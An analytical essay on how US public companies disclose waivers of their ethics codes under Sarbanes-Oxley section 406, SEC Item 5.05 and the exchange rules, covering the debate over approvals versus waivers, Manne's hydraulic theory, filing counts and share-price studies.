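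Neither exchange's code rule requires the directors who vote on a waiver to be independent of management. They often are, because other listing rules require audit committees to consist of independent directors, but a company could give the task to a different committee. This matters most at companies where one person or group holds more than half the votes. Under NYSE (2026), such companies do not need a majority of independent directors, though they must still have a code and disclose waivers.

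Only Nasdaq requires companies to give reasons for a waiver. It argues that disclosure assures investors that companies grant waivers only where they are "truly necessary and warranted" and limit them to protect shareholders. But its rule does not require companies to describe those limits, and it sets no standard for how detailed the reasons must be. A statement that the directors thought the deal was in the company's interest might be enough.

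Until 2023, only the full board of a Nasdaq company could waive the code for a director or executive officer. Nasdaq filed a rule change that August to let board committees do it too, and freewritings.law's *Waivers of Code of Conduct for Nasdaq-Listed Companies* (2023) gives September 20 as the effective date. Nasdaq said the change would let companies assign oversight of the code where it worked best. It also wanted the rule to match the NYSE's and to be consistent with its own rule that lets an audit committee or another independent body of the board approve related-party transactions. Dunshee suggested in *Codes of Conduct* (2023) that companies consider the change when they next reviewed their committees' charters.

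With the change, fewer directors need to take part in a waiver. I doubt this alone makes the decision worse. Enron's Finance Committee held the discussion of LJM2 that Winokur remembered as vigorous, and the full board gave its approval the next day without correcting what the committee had missed.

Nasdaq tightened its rule for foreign companies at the same time. They now have four business days to disclose a waiver, where before they could wait until their next annual report, as the SEC's rule allows. The NYSE still lets foreign companies follow home-country practice instead of its code rule, but they must disclose significant differences from what it requires of American companies.

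None of these rules requires a company to disclose waivers for employees below executive rank. Ryan Specialty, for example, lets its chief compliance officer waive violations by anyone who is not a director or executive officer, and its code does not commit the company to disclosing those decisions.

### The SEC's current reforms

The SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, which contains Item 406. The work began in May 2025 with executive pay. In January 2026, SEC Chair Atkins ordered a "comprehensive review" of the regulation, arguing that it produces too much immaterial information (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). According to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*, the next phase covers the regulation's other requirements, and the SEC took comments on them until April 13, 2026.

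The SEC's main proposals of 2026 deal with subjects other than ethics codes. In May it proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026) describes. Two weeks later it proposed simpler categories of reporting company and easier public offerings, which Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* (2026) summarises. The SEC (2026) has also proposed rescinding its rule on shareholder proposals. On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure of executive and director pay, which would focus on the chief executive and finance chief. That proposal is open for comment, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in effect. In the eCFR, Item 406's definition of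 a code of ethics still ends with accountability, and the item still refers companies to Item 5.05.

Some of these proposals could affect waivers indirectly. If companies publish fewer periodic reports, investors will depend more on prompt notices for news between reports. If the SEC rescinds the shareholder-proposal rule, investors who object to a waiver may lose one way to press the board about it.

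The SEC could narrow Item 406, but it cannot abolish the duty to disclose waivers for senior financial officers unless Congress changes the statute that requires it. The SEC has more freedom over the parts it added, such as the coverage of chief executives and the definition of an implicit waiver.

### From the vote to the filing

Suppose the manufacturer in the warehouse example is an American company listed on the NYSE. Its finance chief wants to sell the company her building for $4 million without the two appraisals that the code requires.

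On Monday, May 18, 2026, she reports her interest to the general counsel and asks for a waiver. The audit committee discusses her request on May 27 and asks for more information. Neither event requires disclosure, because nobody has approved a waiver. If the committee turned her down, Item 5.05 would never require the company to reveal that she had asked.

On Wednesday, June 3, the committee votes to let the sale go ahead without appraisals, on the condition that she refund the difference if a later valuation shows that the company overpaid. This vote grants a waiver, which the company must disclose by Tuesday, June 9, counting Thursday as day one.

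Small changes to the facts would remove the duty under Item 5.05. If the committee had obtained both appraisals and approved the price, it would have followed the code. If it had accepted one appraisal instead of two, the company might have judged the departure immaterial, though the NYSE's rule on "any waiver" could still apply. If the seller had been an outside director, only the exchange's rule would have required disclosure. If she had managed a regional sales office, below executive rank, neither rule would have required it.

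The company files its notice on June 9. The notice names the finance chief, gives the date of the waiver and explains that the committee waived the appraisal requirement for a sale of property to the company. It can omit the $4 million price, the refund condition and the committee's reasons. A Nasdaq company would have to include the reasons.

In July the parties agree to raise the price to $4.5 million. Item 5.05 requires no further disclosure unless the change needs another waiver. The terms of Enron's first deal with LJM1 also changed after the board approved it.

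In the autumn a valuer puts the building at $3.9 million. The finance chief refuses to refund the difference, and the chief executive lets the matter drop. This looks like an implicit waiver, but the refund was the committee's condition, not a provision of the code, so the company could argue that it need not disclose anything. The same argument would have applied to many of the failures at Enron, where officers neglected controls that the board had attached to Fastow's waivers.

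The following spring, the company reports the sale among its related-party transactions. If it had posted the June notice on its website instead of filing a Form 8-K, it could take the notice down in June 2027, but would then have to keep the information for five more years in case the SEC asked for it.

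## How a company can permit a conflict without disclosing a waiver

The manufacturer in the warehouse example could have allowed the same sale at the same price without a notice if its code had been different. If the code barred officers from selling property to the company "without the audit committee's approval", the company could argue that the committee had approved the sale rather than waived the rule. If the code only required officers to treat the company fairly, it would contain no appraisal rule to waive.

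### The bar association's letter and the SEC's silence

When the SEC proposed its rule in October 2002, it asked whether a waiver was a distinct and formal enough event for companies to recognise. The American Bar Association's Committee on Federal Regulation of Securities (2002), speaking only for itself, replied in a letter on December 19 that "waiver" was ambiguous and "implicit waiver" more so. It listed three decisions that it thought the SEC should not count as waivers: not disciplining someone for a violation, only reprimanding them, and concluding, after investigating the facts or interpreting the code, that no violation had occurred.

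The committee also gave two examples of permission. Many codes ban "lavish" gifts and leave supervisors to decide which gifts are lavish. Many also bar officers from doing business with relatives, although in a remote place a relative may be the only supplier. The committee could not tell whether companies would have to report such decisions.

These examples differ more than the letter implied. A supervisor who decides that a $60 dinner is not lavish is applying the ban, while a company that buys cement from an officer's brother because nobody else sells it nearby is making an exception to a ban, even if the purchase is sensible.

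The SEC had predicted that waivers would be "relatively rare events". The committee doubted this because the number would depend on how companies drafted their codes. It warned of a large number of filings about routine decisions, and asked the SEC to drop implicit waivers and require companies to disclose only material waivers, without naming the officer. It argued that naming officers might encourage them to hide the conduct that the code was meant to limit.

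In the final rule, the SEC limited waivers to material departures but kept the requirements to disclose implicit waivers and to name the officer. It did not address whether permission given under a code's own procedure is a departure. Langevoort calls this a "strategic silence". He thinks the SEC's staff could hardly have missed the question, and that by not answering it the SEC let the lawyers' narrow reading stand without admitting how little of section 406 that reading would leave.

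According to Langevoort, the committee took the position that an approval is not a waiver, but its letter is less definite. The committee took that position on findings that nobody had broken the code, but on gifts and relatives it only complained that the proposal was unclear. The SEC therefore left a question unanswered, which is weaker evidence that it agreed with the committee than silence after a plain statement would have been. The SEC may also have had no strategy, since it was, as Langevoort notes, writing many larger and more contentious rules under the same deadlines.

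### Approvals in company codes

Some companies adopted the narrow reading. Madoka Mori (2006), in *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*, called it "hypertechnical" and argued that it keeps investors from learning about officers' conflicts in time. Langevoort reports that Mori's 2007 published version cited a well-known corporate lawyer who urged clients to narrow what might count as a waiver, and one company's code under which an approval did not count as a waiver.

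A company can get the same result without such a blunt definition. The code of conduct on TD Bank's website has an "Approval/Clarification Process" and a separate section on waivers. In the approval process, the reviewer considers whether the plan "poses a threat to the integrity of the Company". The human resources department keeps the written requests and answers in the company's own files.

Under the investment bank Moelis' *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics*, an employee who learns of an investment opportunity through the job may not take it "without the prior written approval of the General Counsel". Because the rule itself allows for approval, an employee who gets it has followed the rule and needs no waiver.

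TD Bank's rule on deals with insiders is stricter because it sets a test that approval alone cannot satisfy. Under the code, any such deal "must be conducted at arm's length", on terms at least as good for the company as an outsider would offer. For its banking subsidiaries, an asset deal with an executive officer or director must be on market terms, and one worth more than 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus also needs advance approval from a majority of the disinterested directors. To let an officer buy a building from the bank at half its value, the directors would have to waive the rule.

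When a code is worded more loosely, even whether a conflict exists is a matter of judgment. The code of Royalty Pharma, which buys royalties on medicines, lists situations that "may constitute a conflict of interest", such as working for a supplier or having an interest in one of the company's transactions. If a reviewer decides that an officer's small stake in a supplier is not a conflict, the company can treat that decision as an interpretation of the code. The bar association's committee wanted to exempt such interpretations.

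### Is an approval a departure from the code?

Mori argues that section 406 fails in its purpose if permission granted under a code's own procedure never counts as a waiver. Under that reading, Enron could have given Fastow the same permission after 2003 and filed nothing under the rule his case inspired. Mori wanted the SEC to require prompt disclosure of every such approval for senior officers.

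Langevoort made the opposing case in 2010, in his reply to Rodrigues and Stegemoller, who shared Mori's concern. He pointed out that company law normally leaves such conflicts to directors with no stake in the deal. Rodrigues's *From Loyalty to Conflict* (2009) explains that in Delaware, the main source of American corporate law, an insider who deals with the company can avoid breaching the duty of loyalty by using one of the statute's safe harbours. Congress showed no sign of wanting to replace this system. If a code adopts that system and the directors find a deal fair, they may simply have concluded that nothing is wrong.

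Mondaq's *Nasdaq Proposes to Amend Listing Rules Regarding Waivers of Code of Conduct* shows that Nasdaq also has separate listing rules for code waivers and for the approval of related-party transactions. This supports Langevoort's argument only a little, since a single deal might need both a waiver and approval.

However, state law may be the wrong standard for listed companies. Barclift (2008), in *Codes of Ethics and State Fiduciary Duties*, argued that the exchanges require codes that prohibit conflicts of interest, and that this is inconsistent with Delaware law. Barclift was objecting to the exchanges' intrusion into state law, but if Barclift read their rules correctly, directors could approve a deal that is lawful in Delaware and still be making an exception to the code. The argument is stronger for the NYSE, whose commentary calls for a policy prohibiting conflicts, than for Nasdaq,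 which Rodrigues describes as requiring only a code that meets the Sarbanes-Oxley standards. Even an NYSE company could answer that its policy prohibits only unapproved conflicts.

Langevoort has the better argument about the wording of the SEC's rule, because a waiver requires a "material departure from a provision" and an officer who does what the provision says has not departed from it. But Mori is more persuasive about the rule's purpose, and Langevoort largely concedes this. He suspects that the broad reading is closer to what the drafters of section 406 intended, but says they should have written "approval" if they meant that. He gives little weight to the Senate investigators' use of "waiver" for the Enron decisions, because Congress does not vote on investigative reports and the investigators did not necessarily draft the statute.

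Langevoort's reading is most convincing when the code gives directors a standard to apply. Directors who check that a price is fair, for example, are carrying out the rule. But if a code bars conflicts "without the consent of the board" and gives no grounds for consent, the board can excuse anyone for any reason, and its consent is hard to distinguish from a waiver. Enron's code falls between these cases. Its standard was that the officer's interest should not harm the company, which was so vague that Lay could meet it just by declaring that there was no harm.

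Langevoort also doubted that broader disclosure would have achieved much. Waivers and approvals both imply that independent directors considered a deal fair, and insiders will hide the worst facts about the worst deals anyway. In his view, loyalty-based disclosure rules are useful mainly because they give investors a federal claim when a company conceals something, and investors already had such claims without section 406. Enron did hide damaging facts, disclosing Fastow's role but not his profits. But if a waiver and an approval give investors the same information, there is little reason for them to learn of a waiver within four days and an approval the following spring, which counts against the narrow reading.

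### Were the lawyers at fault?

Rodrigues and Stegemoller blamed securities lawyers for evading the spirit of the rule. Langevoort disagreed. He wrote that most lawyers, including respectable ones, feel no moral duty to fill a gap that Congress or an agency has left in a rule, especially when the agency shows no interest in filling it, and even more so when they doubt that the law is legitimate. He reported that lawyers widely believed after 2002 that too much of Sarbanes-Oxley was political theatre at the expense of honest companies and their shareholders. He added that the act made securities lawyers' advice more valuable, which gave them a reason not to question the act too strongly.

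Langevoort thinks the narrow reading spread because lawyers learn from one another, especially from the leading practitioners who run committees like the bar association's. The SEC apparently never challenged this reading in public, though he acknowledges that its staff may have done so privately when reviewing companies' filings.

Langevoort is right that the SEC bears more of the responsibility. The committee told the SEC in a public letter that the term was unclear and asked for a definition that resolved the examples it gave. The SEC could have answered in one sentence. Langevoort's defence of the profession covers a lawyer who reads an ambiguous rule in a client's favour, but it is weaker for one who advises a company to relabel a decision that its directors regard as an exception.

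### Manne's hydraulic theory

A company that weakens its code does not need to dispute what counts as a "waiver", because the deal it wants to permit no longer breaks any rule. In *The Hydraulic Theory of Disclosure Regulation and Other Costs of Disclosure*, the law professor Geoffrey Manne (2007) predicted that section 406 would encourage companies to weaken their codes. He took the term "hydraulic" from an article on campaign finance, which argued that limits on political donations divert the money rather than eliminate it.

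When a disclosure rule makes some conduct less attractive, people may behave better, as the rule's supporters hope, or they may switch to any substitute they find less burdensome than disclosure. Manne compares this with seat-belt laws. Drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully, which offsets some of the benefit and puts pedestrians at greater risk. He argues that disclosure deters bad waivers only if ethics codes stay as strict as before. If a company finds rewriting its code less burdensome than publicising waivers, it will rewrite the code. Its officers' conduct will then stay the same or get worse, and shareholders will hear less about it.

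Suppose the manufacturer expects its top officers to propose two deals over the next five years that are good for the company but cannot meet the appraisal rule. It can waive the rule for both, refuse both, or remove the rule from its code. Refusing would cost $300,000 in lost profit on each deal. Removing the rule would cost $50,000 in legal work and $300,000 in overpayments that appraisals would have caught on other insider deals. A private waiver costs $20,000 in directors' and lawyers' time. A disclosed waiver costs $250,000 because it also brings questions from shareholders, bad publicity and a risk of lawsuits.

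| Choice | Cost if waivers stay private | Cost if the company must disclose waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and waive it twice | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| Keep the rule and refuse both deals | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Remove the rule | $350,000 | $350,000 |

When waivers are private, the company keeps the strict rule and makes two exceptions. Once it must disclose waivers, removing the rule becomes the cheapest choice. Shareholders then lose $300,000 to overpayments that the old rule would have prevented, and they receive no waiver notice for either deal.

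The incentive is even stronger if the people who write the code consider only their own interests. Officers and directors bear some of the bad publicity, while shareholders bear the overpayments. Manne calls disclosed waivers "(privately) costly" to stress that the option that is best for the people making the decision may be expensive for everyone else.

### When a weaker code is not cheaper

Manne accepts that disclosure can work when the alternatives cost more. If refusing each deal in the invented example cost only $100,000, the company would refuse both for $200,000 and keep its rule, as supporters of section 406 wanted.

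The company would also keep the rule if other people valued it enough. If lenders distrusted a manufacturer that let officers sell it property without appraisals, and charged it an extra $200,000 as a result, removing the rule would cost $550,000, and the company would do better to keep it and disclose two waivers. Lenders would have to read the code and understand what the company had removed, which is easier with an appraisal rule than with general language about fairness.

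A law or listing rule could forbid the weaker code. Rodrigues and Stegemoller argued that section 406 may already do so, because the statute describes a code as standards "reasonably necessary" to promote the ethical handling of conflicts, and a ban on related-party transactions may be necessary for that. On the blog Truth on the Market, Manne called the argument a stretch and said he knew of no court or SEC decision that supported it. Manne's argument is stronger, because Congress did not require companies to have a code at all, and the SEC let them choose the specific provisions.

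The SEC had also made loose codes easier to write when it dropped the avoidance of conflicts from its definition of a code of ethics. In the same 2002 letter, the bar association's committee had complained that this element overlapped confusingly with the one on ethical conduct and suggested merging them. The exchanges' rules set a higher minimum for listed companies, but general wording can satisfy those rules too.

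Finally, an amendment may attract as much attention as a waiver. This is the most serious difficulty in applying Manne's theory to section 406, because companies must disclose both within four business days. If announcing the end of the appraisal rule caused $250,000 in bad publicity, removing the rule would cost $600,000, and the company would keep it.

An amendment is easier to overlook than a waiver. The notice names no officer and need not mention any deal, and one amendment can replace years of waivers. It also appears among many routine changes. In Form 8-K filings from the first half of 2007, Rodrigues counted 56 amendments and 42 new codes. Some companies also tell readers to expect revisions. The board of FBRT, a real-estate finance company, describes its *Code of Ethics* (2025) as an "evolving set of conduct guidelines" that it may modify "as circumstances warrant". A company that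 adopted its first code after 2002 could avoid disclosing even an amendment by writing loose rules from the start, since it would have no stricter version to amend.

### Did companies weaken their codes?

In 2007 Manne wrote that companies had already begun to rewrite their codes, but his main support was a 2003 *Harvard Law Review* note that predicted how they would behave. According to the note, company lawyers might recommend very narrow codes because they feared that investors would misjudge a sensible waiver, or that a court would condemn it in hindsight if the deal went badly. A 2004 handbook for lawyers, which Rodrigues quotes, shows that such advice existed. It said that the fewer waivers a company needed, the better, but warned against drafting a code solely to minimise waivers, since the code might then fall short of SEC and exchange requirements.

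Evidence of actual rewriting is thinner. Rodrigues cites Joshua Newberg's finding that companies made "relatively modest" changes to their codes in response to section 406. *The Cut and Paste Society* (2012), a study of the codes of 75 American companies in five industries, found that the codes' content and language had converged in ways regulators did not want. This fits Langevoort's picture of lawyers copying one another, but convergence alone does not show that the codes became weaker.

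Rodrigues and Stegemoller found many codes that did not forbid conflicts like Enron's, and Manne said their work vindicated his prediction. In the same post on Truth on the Market, he conceded that they had not shown that Sarbanes-Oxley caused the loose wording: "For all I know they were already watered down." To test the theory, researchers would have to compare the same companies' codes before and after the rule and check whether companies that expected to need more waivers loosened their codes more.

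Manne is persuasive about the incentive, but the evidence does not establish that companies acted on it. Some may have had no need to. Rodrigues points out that investors might be able to sue over a concealed insider deal whether or not the company also failed to disclose a waiver. If hiding the waiver adds little to a company's legal risk, the company can keep a strict code and make exceptions privately without rewriting it.

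## How often waivers are disclosed and how investors react

Public companies disclose very few waivers of their ethics codes. For *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Rodrigues and Stegemoller picked 200 companies at random and found that together they had disclosed only one waiver under section 406 in five years. They also studied all 36 waivers that companies had filed with the SEC in the six years after Sarbanes-Oxley became law.

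The count alone cannot show whether boards made fewer exceptions or only announced fewer. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could look for unannounced exceptions because another rule requires companies to report many of the same deals.

### Checking waivers against insider deals

Companies must report related-party transactions each year, even if the board never considered them exceptions to the code. Researchers can therefore compare the waivers with the insider deals listed in proxy statements.

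Suppose a proxy statement shows that a company paid $300,000 to a firm its chief executive owns. If the company's code forbids such payments, it should have disclosed a waiver, and a missing notice suggests that it broke the disclosure rule. If the code allows them, the company had nothing to waive and could lawfully wait to disclose the payment until the spring proxy statement.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 cases in which a company appeared to have violated section 406, and another 70 in which the code was too loose to forbid the kind of conflict that Fastow had at Enron. If each case involved a different company, about one company in six had apparently violated the rule and about one in three had a code that loose.

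These 103 cases make it unlikely that waivers were rare because insiders had stopped doing business with their companies. The rule may still have prevented some deals. In 2009, Rodrigues suggested that it might force boards to refuse waivers they would once have granted freely, but she thought it just as likely that companies were granting waivers, especially implicit ones, without disclosing them. To measure any deterrent effect, researchers would need to know how many such deals companies made before 2003.

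The 33 apparent violations may not all be violations. A company must report a related-party deal above a fixed dollar amount, but it must disclose a waiver only if the departure from the code is material, and some of the 33 companies may have judged that theirs was not. Rodrigues and Stegemoller also doubted that companies were complying with Item 1.01, the part of Form 8-K that covers material agreements. Langevoort replied that the materiality test likewise makes compliance with that item hard to check.

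Other companies may have regarded the directors' consent as an approval under the code. This defence works only if the code provided for consent and "waiver" is read narrowly, as Langevoort argued it should be. A few companies may also have announced a waiver on their websites and removed the notice after the required 12 months, before anyone looked for it.

Langevoort disagreed with Rodrigues and Stegemoller about the law but did not dispute their counts. He called the article "extremely valuable" for its empirical findings and agreed that section 406 had produced little of value, though he said few thoughtful observers had ever expected more.

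Rodrigues and Stegemoller wrote of the 70 loose codes that companies had evaded illegality by "watering down their codes", which implies that the codes had once been stricter. Manne noted in *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (Truth on the Market, 2010) that the study did not test whether they had been.

### The waivers that companies file

Most companies had no duty to report waivers until early 2004, so the 36 filed waivers probably date mainly from the last four and a half of the six years. That is about eight a year. Rodrigues found a similar rate in the Form 8-K filings on ethics codes from the first half of 2007. Only four disclosed waivers, and the rest reported amendments or new codes.

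Three of the four waivers let someone trade or give away shares during a blackout period, when a company bars its insiders from dealing in its stock:

- American Capital Strategies, an investment firm, let two officers set up a plan that would trade their shares on a fixed scheme they could not control.
- National Coal allowed the sale of one block of shares to a single institutional investor. Its board noted that the company had published its annual results seven days earlier and that its trading windows were five months apart.
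- Open Solutions, a software company, let its chairman and chief executive donate shares to charity. The board said he had no inside information and had chosen the date for tax planning.

The fourth waiver involved dealings between PriceSmart, which runs warehouse stores, and its insiders. The company disclosed that its managers had "from time to time" used a private plane partly owned by some of its officers and stockholders. It said it paid the market price or less for the flights. PriceSmart had also bought a one-sixteenth share of a corporate jet from a company owned by management, at a rate it said was better than NetJets, an outside supplier, would have offered.

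Rodrigues considered all four waivers "routine, innocuous, and mundane", and none was nearly as serious as what Enron's board had allowed Fastow to do. Four filings are too few to establish a pattern, but the number that concerned blackout periods may not be an accident. A blackout rule sets the dates when insiders may not trade, so a company can hardly argue that a trade on one of those dates complied. A rule against conflicts of interest leaves much more room to argue that an officer's plan was fair or involved no conflict. If companies disclose waivers mainly when the rule leaves little room for interpretation, investors will learn about a chief executive's gift to charity but not about more serious decisions made under vaguer rules.

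Some later waivers did involve serious conflicts. cch-secinfo's *Registrants Disclosing Amendments or Waiver of a Code of Ethics Provision* (2011), a post by researchers who monitored SEC filings daily, describes one from Nautilus, a fitness equipment maker. In September 2010 Nautilus was selling notes, a form of debt, to buyers that its chairman and chief executive controlled or had an interest in. The company waived its code "to the extent that" his control "may constitute a 'conflict of interest'". This wording let Nautilus disclose the arrangement without conceding a conflict. Of the filed waivers described here, this one most resembles Fastow's, because a top officer had an interest in both sides of a financing deal.

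In July 2010 the oil company Gran Tierra Energy disclosed a waiver that let its managers negotiate and sign an agreement with a company whose chief executive sat on Gran Tierra's board. It reported the waiver under Item 8.01, the form's entry for "other events", instead of Item 5.05. This may have been correct, because the conflict was a director's, which Item 5.05 does not cover. In March 2009 the chipmaker Power Integrations had also disclosed a waiver for a new director, who held shares and options in a former employer that was a direct competitor. Counting only waivers filed under Item 5.05 can miss decisions like these.

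Amendments were much more common than waivers. cch-secinfo named four companies that had reported new or revised codes on a single day, January 5, 2011. The latest waiver it cited was Nautilus's, from four months earlier.

### The SEC's forecast and the actual count

When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it estimated the paperwork by assuming that each company would report an amendment or a waiver once every three years and spend five hours preparing each report. About 17,000 companies reported to the SEC at the time, so this implied roughly 5,700 reports a year.

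In *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues examined all 2,121 filings that companies made under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020, an average of about 125 a year. Earlier studies had each used fewer than 50 filings.

The comparison is rough, because the 17,000 companies included foreign ones that could report once a year on a different form. The number of companies has also changed since 2003, and some notices appeared only on websites. To show how much these problems could matter, the table below repeats the calculation for the 7,250 companies listed on an exchange in 2003, and then assumes that three-quarters of all notices went on websites. That share comes from the SEC's guess about how many companies would post their codes online.

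| | All 17,000 reporting companies | The 7,250 listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year under the SEC's forecast | about 5,700 | about 2,400 |
| Reports a year on Form 8-K if three-quarters of notices went on websites | about 1,400 | about 600 |
| Actual filings a year, 2004 to 2020 | about 125 | about 125 |
| Average time between one company's filings | 136 years | 58 years |

Even the lowest version of the forecast is nearly five times the actual number.

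The missing reports are probably mostly amendments, since the SEC had said it expected waivers to be rare. This fits poorly with the theory that companies rewrote their codes to avoid disclosing waivers, because widespread rewriting should have produced many reported amendments. But a company that loosened its code in 2003, before it had to report changes, would not appear in these figures.

The low count also weakens Rodrigues and Stegemoller's criticism that the system is "long on costly and burdensome disclosures". At five hours a report, 125 filings a year would take American companies a total of 625 hours. This excludes the time lawyers spend deciding that a company has nothing to report, which may be greater.

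*8-K Filings & Material Event Disclosure Activity*, a data vendor's programming tutorial, extends the record by two years with counts for 2005 to 2022. Companies reported changing or waiving their ethics codes under Item 5.05 between 74 and 215 times a year, with a median of 127. The median was 143 for bankruptcies and receiverships, and more than 14,000 for changes among directors and top officers.

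Cullinan and colleagues found that companies had filed fewer Item 5.05 reports in recent years. Part of the decline may be unrelated to ethics codes, because companies also filed fewer Form 8-K reports overall. The total fell 40%, from about 117,500 in 2005 to about 70,000 in 2022, according to the monthly figures in the vendor's tutorial. The number of listed companies had also been shrinking since 2000.

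### Sorting the filings by topic

Item 5.05 has one heading for both amendments and waivers, so a list of filings does not show which one a company reported. For example, the nuclear company Terrestrial Energy's *8-K* (2025), from November, has an entry under this heading, and only the text below it can show whether the company reported an amendment or a waiver.

Cullinan and colleagues sorted more than two thousand such texts using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by their vocabulary. The method ignores word order and treats each filing as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words with a probability for each. It starts without labels and looks for the topics, and the mixture in each filing, that best account for the words in all the filings. Words that often occur together, such as "granted" and "blackout", tend to end up in the same topic.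 Researchers then name each topic based on its most typical words.

The software calculates a word's expected share of a filing by multiplying each topic's share of the filing by the word's share of that topic, then adding the results. Suppose a filing is 90% about waivers and 10% about routine updates. If "granted" makes up 2% of the words in the waiver topic and 0.1% in the update topic, its expected share of the filing is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 1.81%. The software adjusts the topic shares and the word shares within each topic until the expected shares match the real filings as closely as possible.

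The SEC's rule has two categories, waivers and amendments, but the researchers identified four topics. One was waivers, and the other three were kinds of amendment: updates and clarifications, substantive changes, and reorganisations in which a company merged its codes into one or split off a separate code for senior financial officers. Updates and clarifications became the most common type over time.

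Filings about waivers and substantive changes were longer and harder to read than the others. This may be because a waiver notice has to name a person, give a date and describe what the company permitted, whereas a company can report a routine update in two standard sentences. That is a simpler explanation than companies hiding bad news in dense prose.

Sorting notices by vocabulary doesn't show how much an amendment matters. If a company changed "officers must obtain two appraisals" to "officers should consider obtaining appraisals", its notice might use the same words as a notice about corrected spelling. Even when a notice falls under the topic of substantive changes, the code could have become either stricter or looser.

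Some notices give readers almost nothing to judge. *Notice of Amendment* (2025), which a company posted on its website that September, lists better image quality, updated links and the replacement of a former employee's quotation with one from a current employee. It also lists "edits to the wording" and states that the changes are not limited to those listed. When companies report trivial changes that the SEC's rule exempts, investors have more notices to read and can't easily find the ones that report changes to someone's duties.

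### Notices that nobody can count

Nobody knows how many waivers companies have disclosed, because companies that disclose them on their websites do not have to file anything. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that waivers were relatively rare and that companies generally disclosed them on their websites rather than on Form 8-K. cch-secinfo also thought the website option probably explained why there were so few filings. Rodrigues acknowledged that, because of this option, she could not draw any conclusion about how often companies granted waivers.

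Website notices could easily double or triple the count, but they are unlikely to account for all the missing waivers. *Placebo Ethics* found 33 apparent violations at 200 companies. If those companies were typical of the 7,250 listed ones, there would have been about 1,200 apparent violations across the market. Companies filed 36 waivers in a slightly longer period. To close the gap, they would have had to post more than 30 notices online for every waiver they filed.

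The number of waivers that companies granted and never disclosed is even harder to estimate. Proxy statements show deals between a company and its insiders, but not a chief executive's trade during a blackout period, a breach the board ignored, or an insider deal the officer concealed from the company. The 33 cases could therefore overstate the violations among the deals Rodrigues and Stegemoller could see and still understate the total.

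### Share prices after a filing

If a waiver tells investors something important, the share price should move when they learn of it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested this with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return that investors would otherwise have expected. The difference is the abnormal return. In a common version of the method,

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

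where *a* and *b* come from the share's past behaviour. Suppose a manufacturer's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and *a* is zero. On the day it announces a waiver, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 0.3%. They should have risen 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −0.9%. One such result means little, because the company may have lost a customer that day. Averaged over many companies, unrelated news tends to cancel out.

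The two researchers found that the market generally did not react to waivers. They concluded that companies disclose waivers only when the information is harmless, and reveal more troubling facts, if at all, in less visible ways. The 2007 waivers that Rodrigues described support the first claim. An event study cannot test whether companies reveal troubling facts less visibly, because it covers only what they announced.

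The result is also weaker than it sounds, because 36 waivers is a small sample for this kind of test. If a typical share moves about 2.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the average over 36 announcements would have a standard error of 2.5% divided by the square root of 36, or about 0.4%. Researchers could then reliably detect only an average reaction of about 0.8% or more.

For a company worth $1 billion, 0.8% is $8 million. If the finance chief in the warehouse example sold her employer a worthless building for $4 million, and investors understood this at once, the shares should fall by 0.4%. An event study of 36 deals like hers would probably find no effect, even though shareholders lost money on every one. Investors might not understand the loss at once, because the notice can leave out the price.

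Share prices often react weakly to Form 8-K filings. *The SEC Form 8-K* (2006), a study of 200 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from January 2000 to August 2004, found that share prices reacted only to changes of accountant and announcements of financial results. The form also covered bankruptcies and changes of control, which matter to shareholders, though a sample of 200 companies would include few of them. The study's explanation was that investors had become desensitised to the filings, whose number had risen by nearly 550% since 2000. Alternatively, investors may already have heard the news from the press or the company.

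### Trading without a change in price

Cullinan and colleagues also found no significant price reaction to Item 5.05 filings, using a much larger sample of 2,121. Under the same assumption about daily movements, a test on that many filings could detect an average reaction of about 0.1%, so this result is much better evidence of no average reaction than the study of 36 waivers. But most of the filings were probably amendments, and averaging across all of them could hide a reaction to the few waivers.

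They did find significant changes in trading volume and volatility, which is how much a price moves in either direction. Both can change without an average change in price. After the manufacturer announces its waiver, some shareholders may sell because they no longer trust the board, while other investors buy because they think the warehouse is a bargain, so more shares change hands at about the same price. Volatility can also rise across many companies if some share prices go up after a notice and others go down, even though the gains and losses cancel out in the average.

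Cullinan and colleagues suggest that the filings may cause investors to disagree, and that this fits the Senate's view that such disclosures interest investors. Their finding is the best evidence that anyone pays attention to these filings. It does not establish that investors were reacting to the ethics code, because companies often report several events in one filing. Terrestrial Energy, for example, reported its ethics-code entry alongside a completed acquisition and a change of control. Anyone who traded on that filing was more likely reacting to the acquisition. A better test would use only filings with no other news and measure waivers separately from amendments.

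A rule can also affect investors without giving them any information, since people may trust companies more because they know the rule exists. The title *Placebo Ethics* refers to this idea. Langevoort noted an argument that such a law is not necessarily bad if it reassures unsophisticated investors at little cost. He did not know whether Congress had intended section 406 as a placebo, whether it worked as one, or whether investors cared at all. Event studies cannot detect such reassurance, because it would not depend on a particular company's filing.

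There is some evidence that the codes themselves do good. *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (Venzuela, 2016) reports that O.C. Ferrell, Linda Ferrell and Saurabh Ahluwalia found fewer earnings restatements where senior financial officers had adopted a code of ethics. A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published and often points to financial mismanagement.

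This finding concerns having a code, not disclosing exceptions to it, so it does not conflict with anything Rodrigues and Stegemoller found. The codes may also not have caused the improvement, since well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt a code and to get their accounts right. Errors were also becoming less common in general. In the vendor's counts, companies' warnings that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts peaked in 2005 and 2006 and then declined until 2020.

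## Enforcement and proposals to repair the rule

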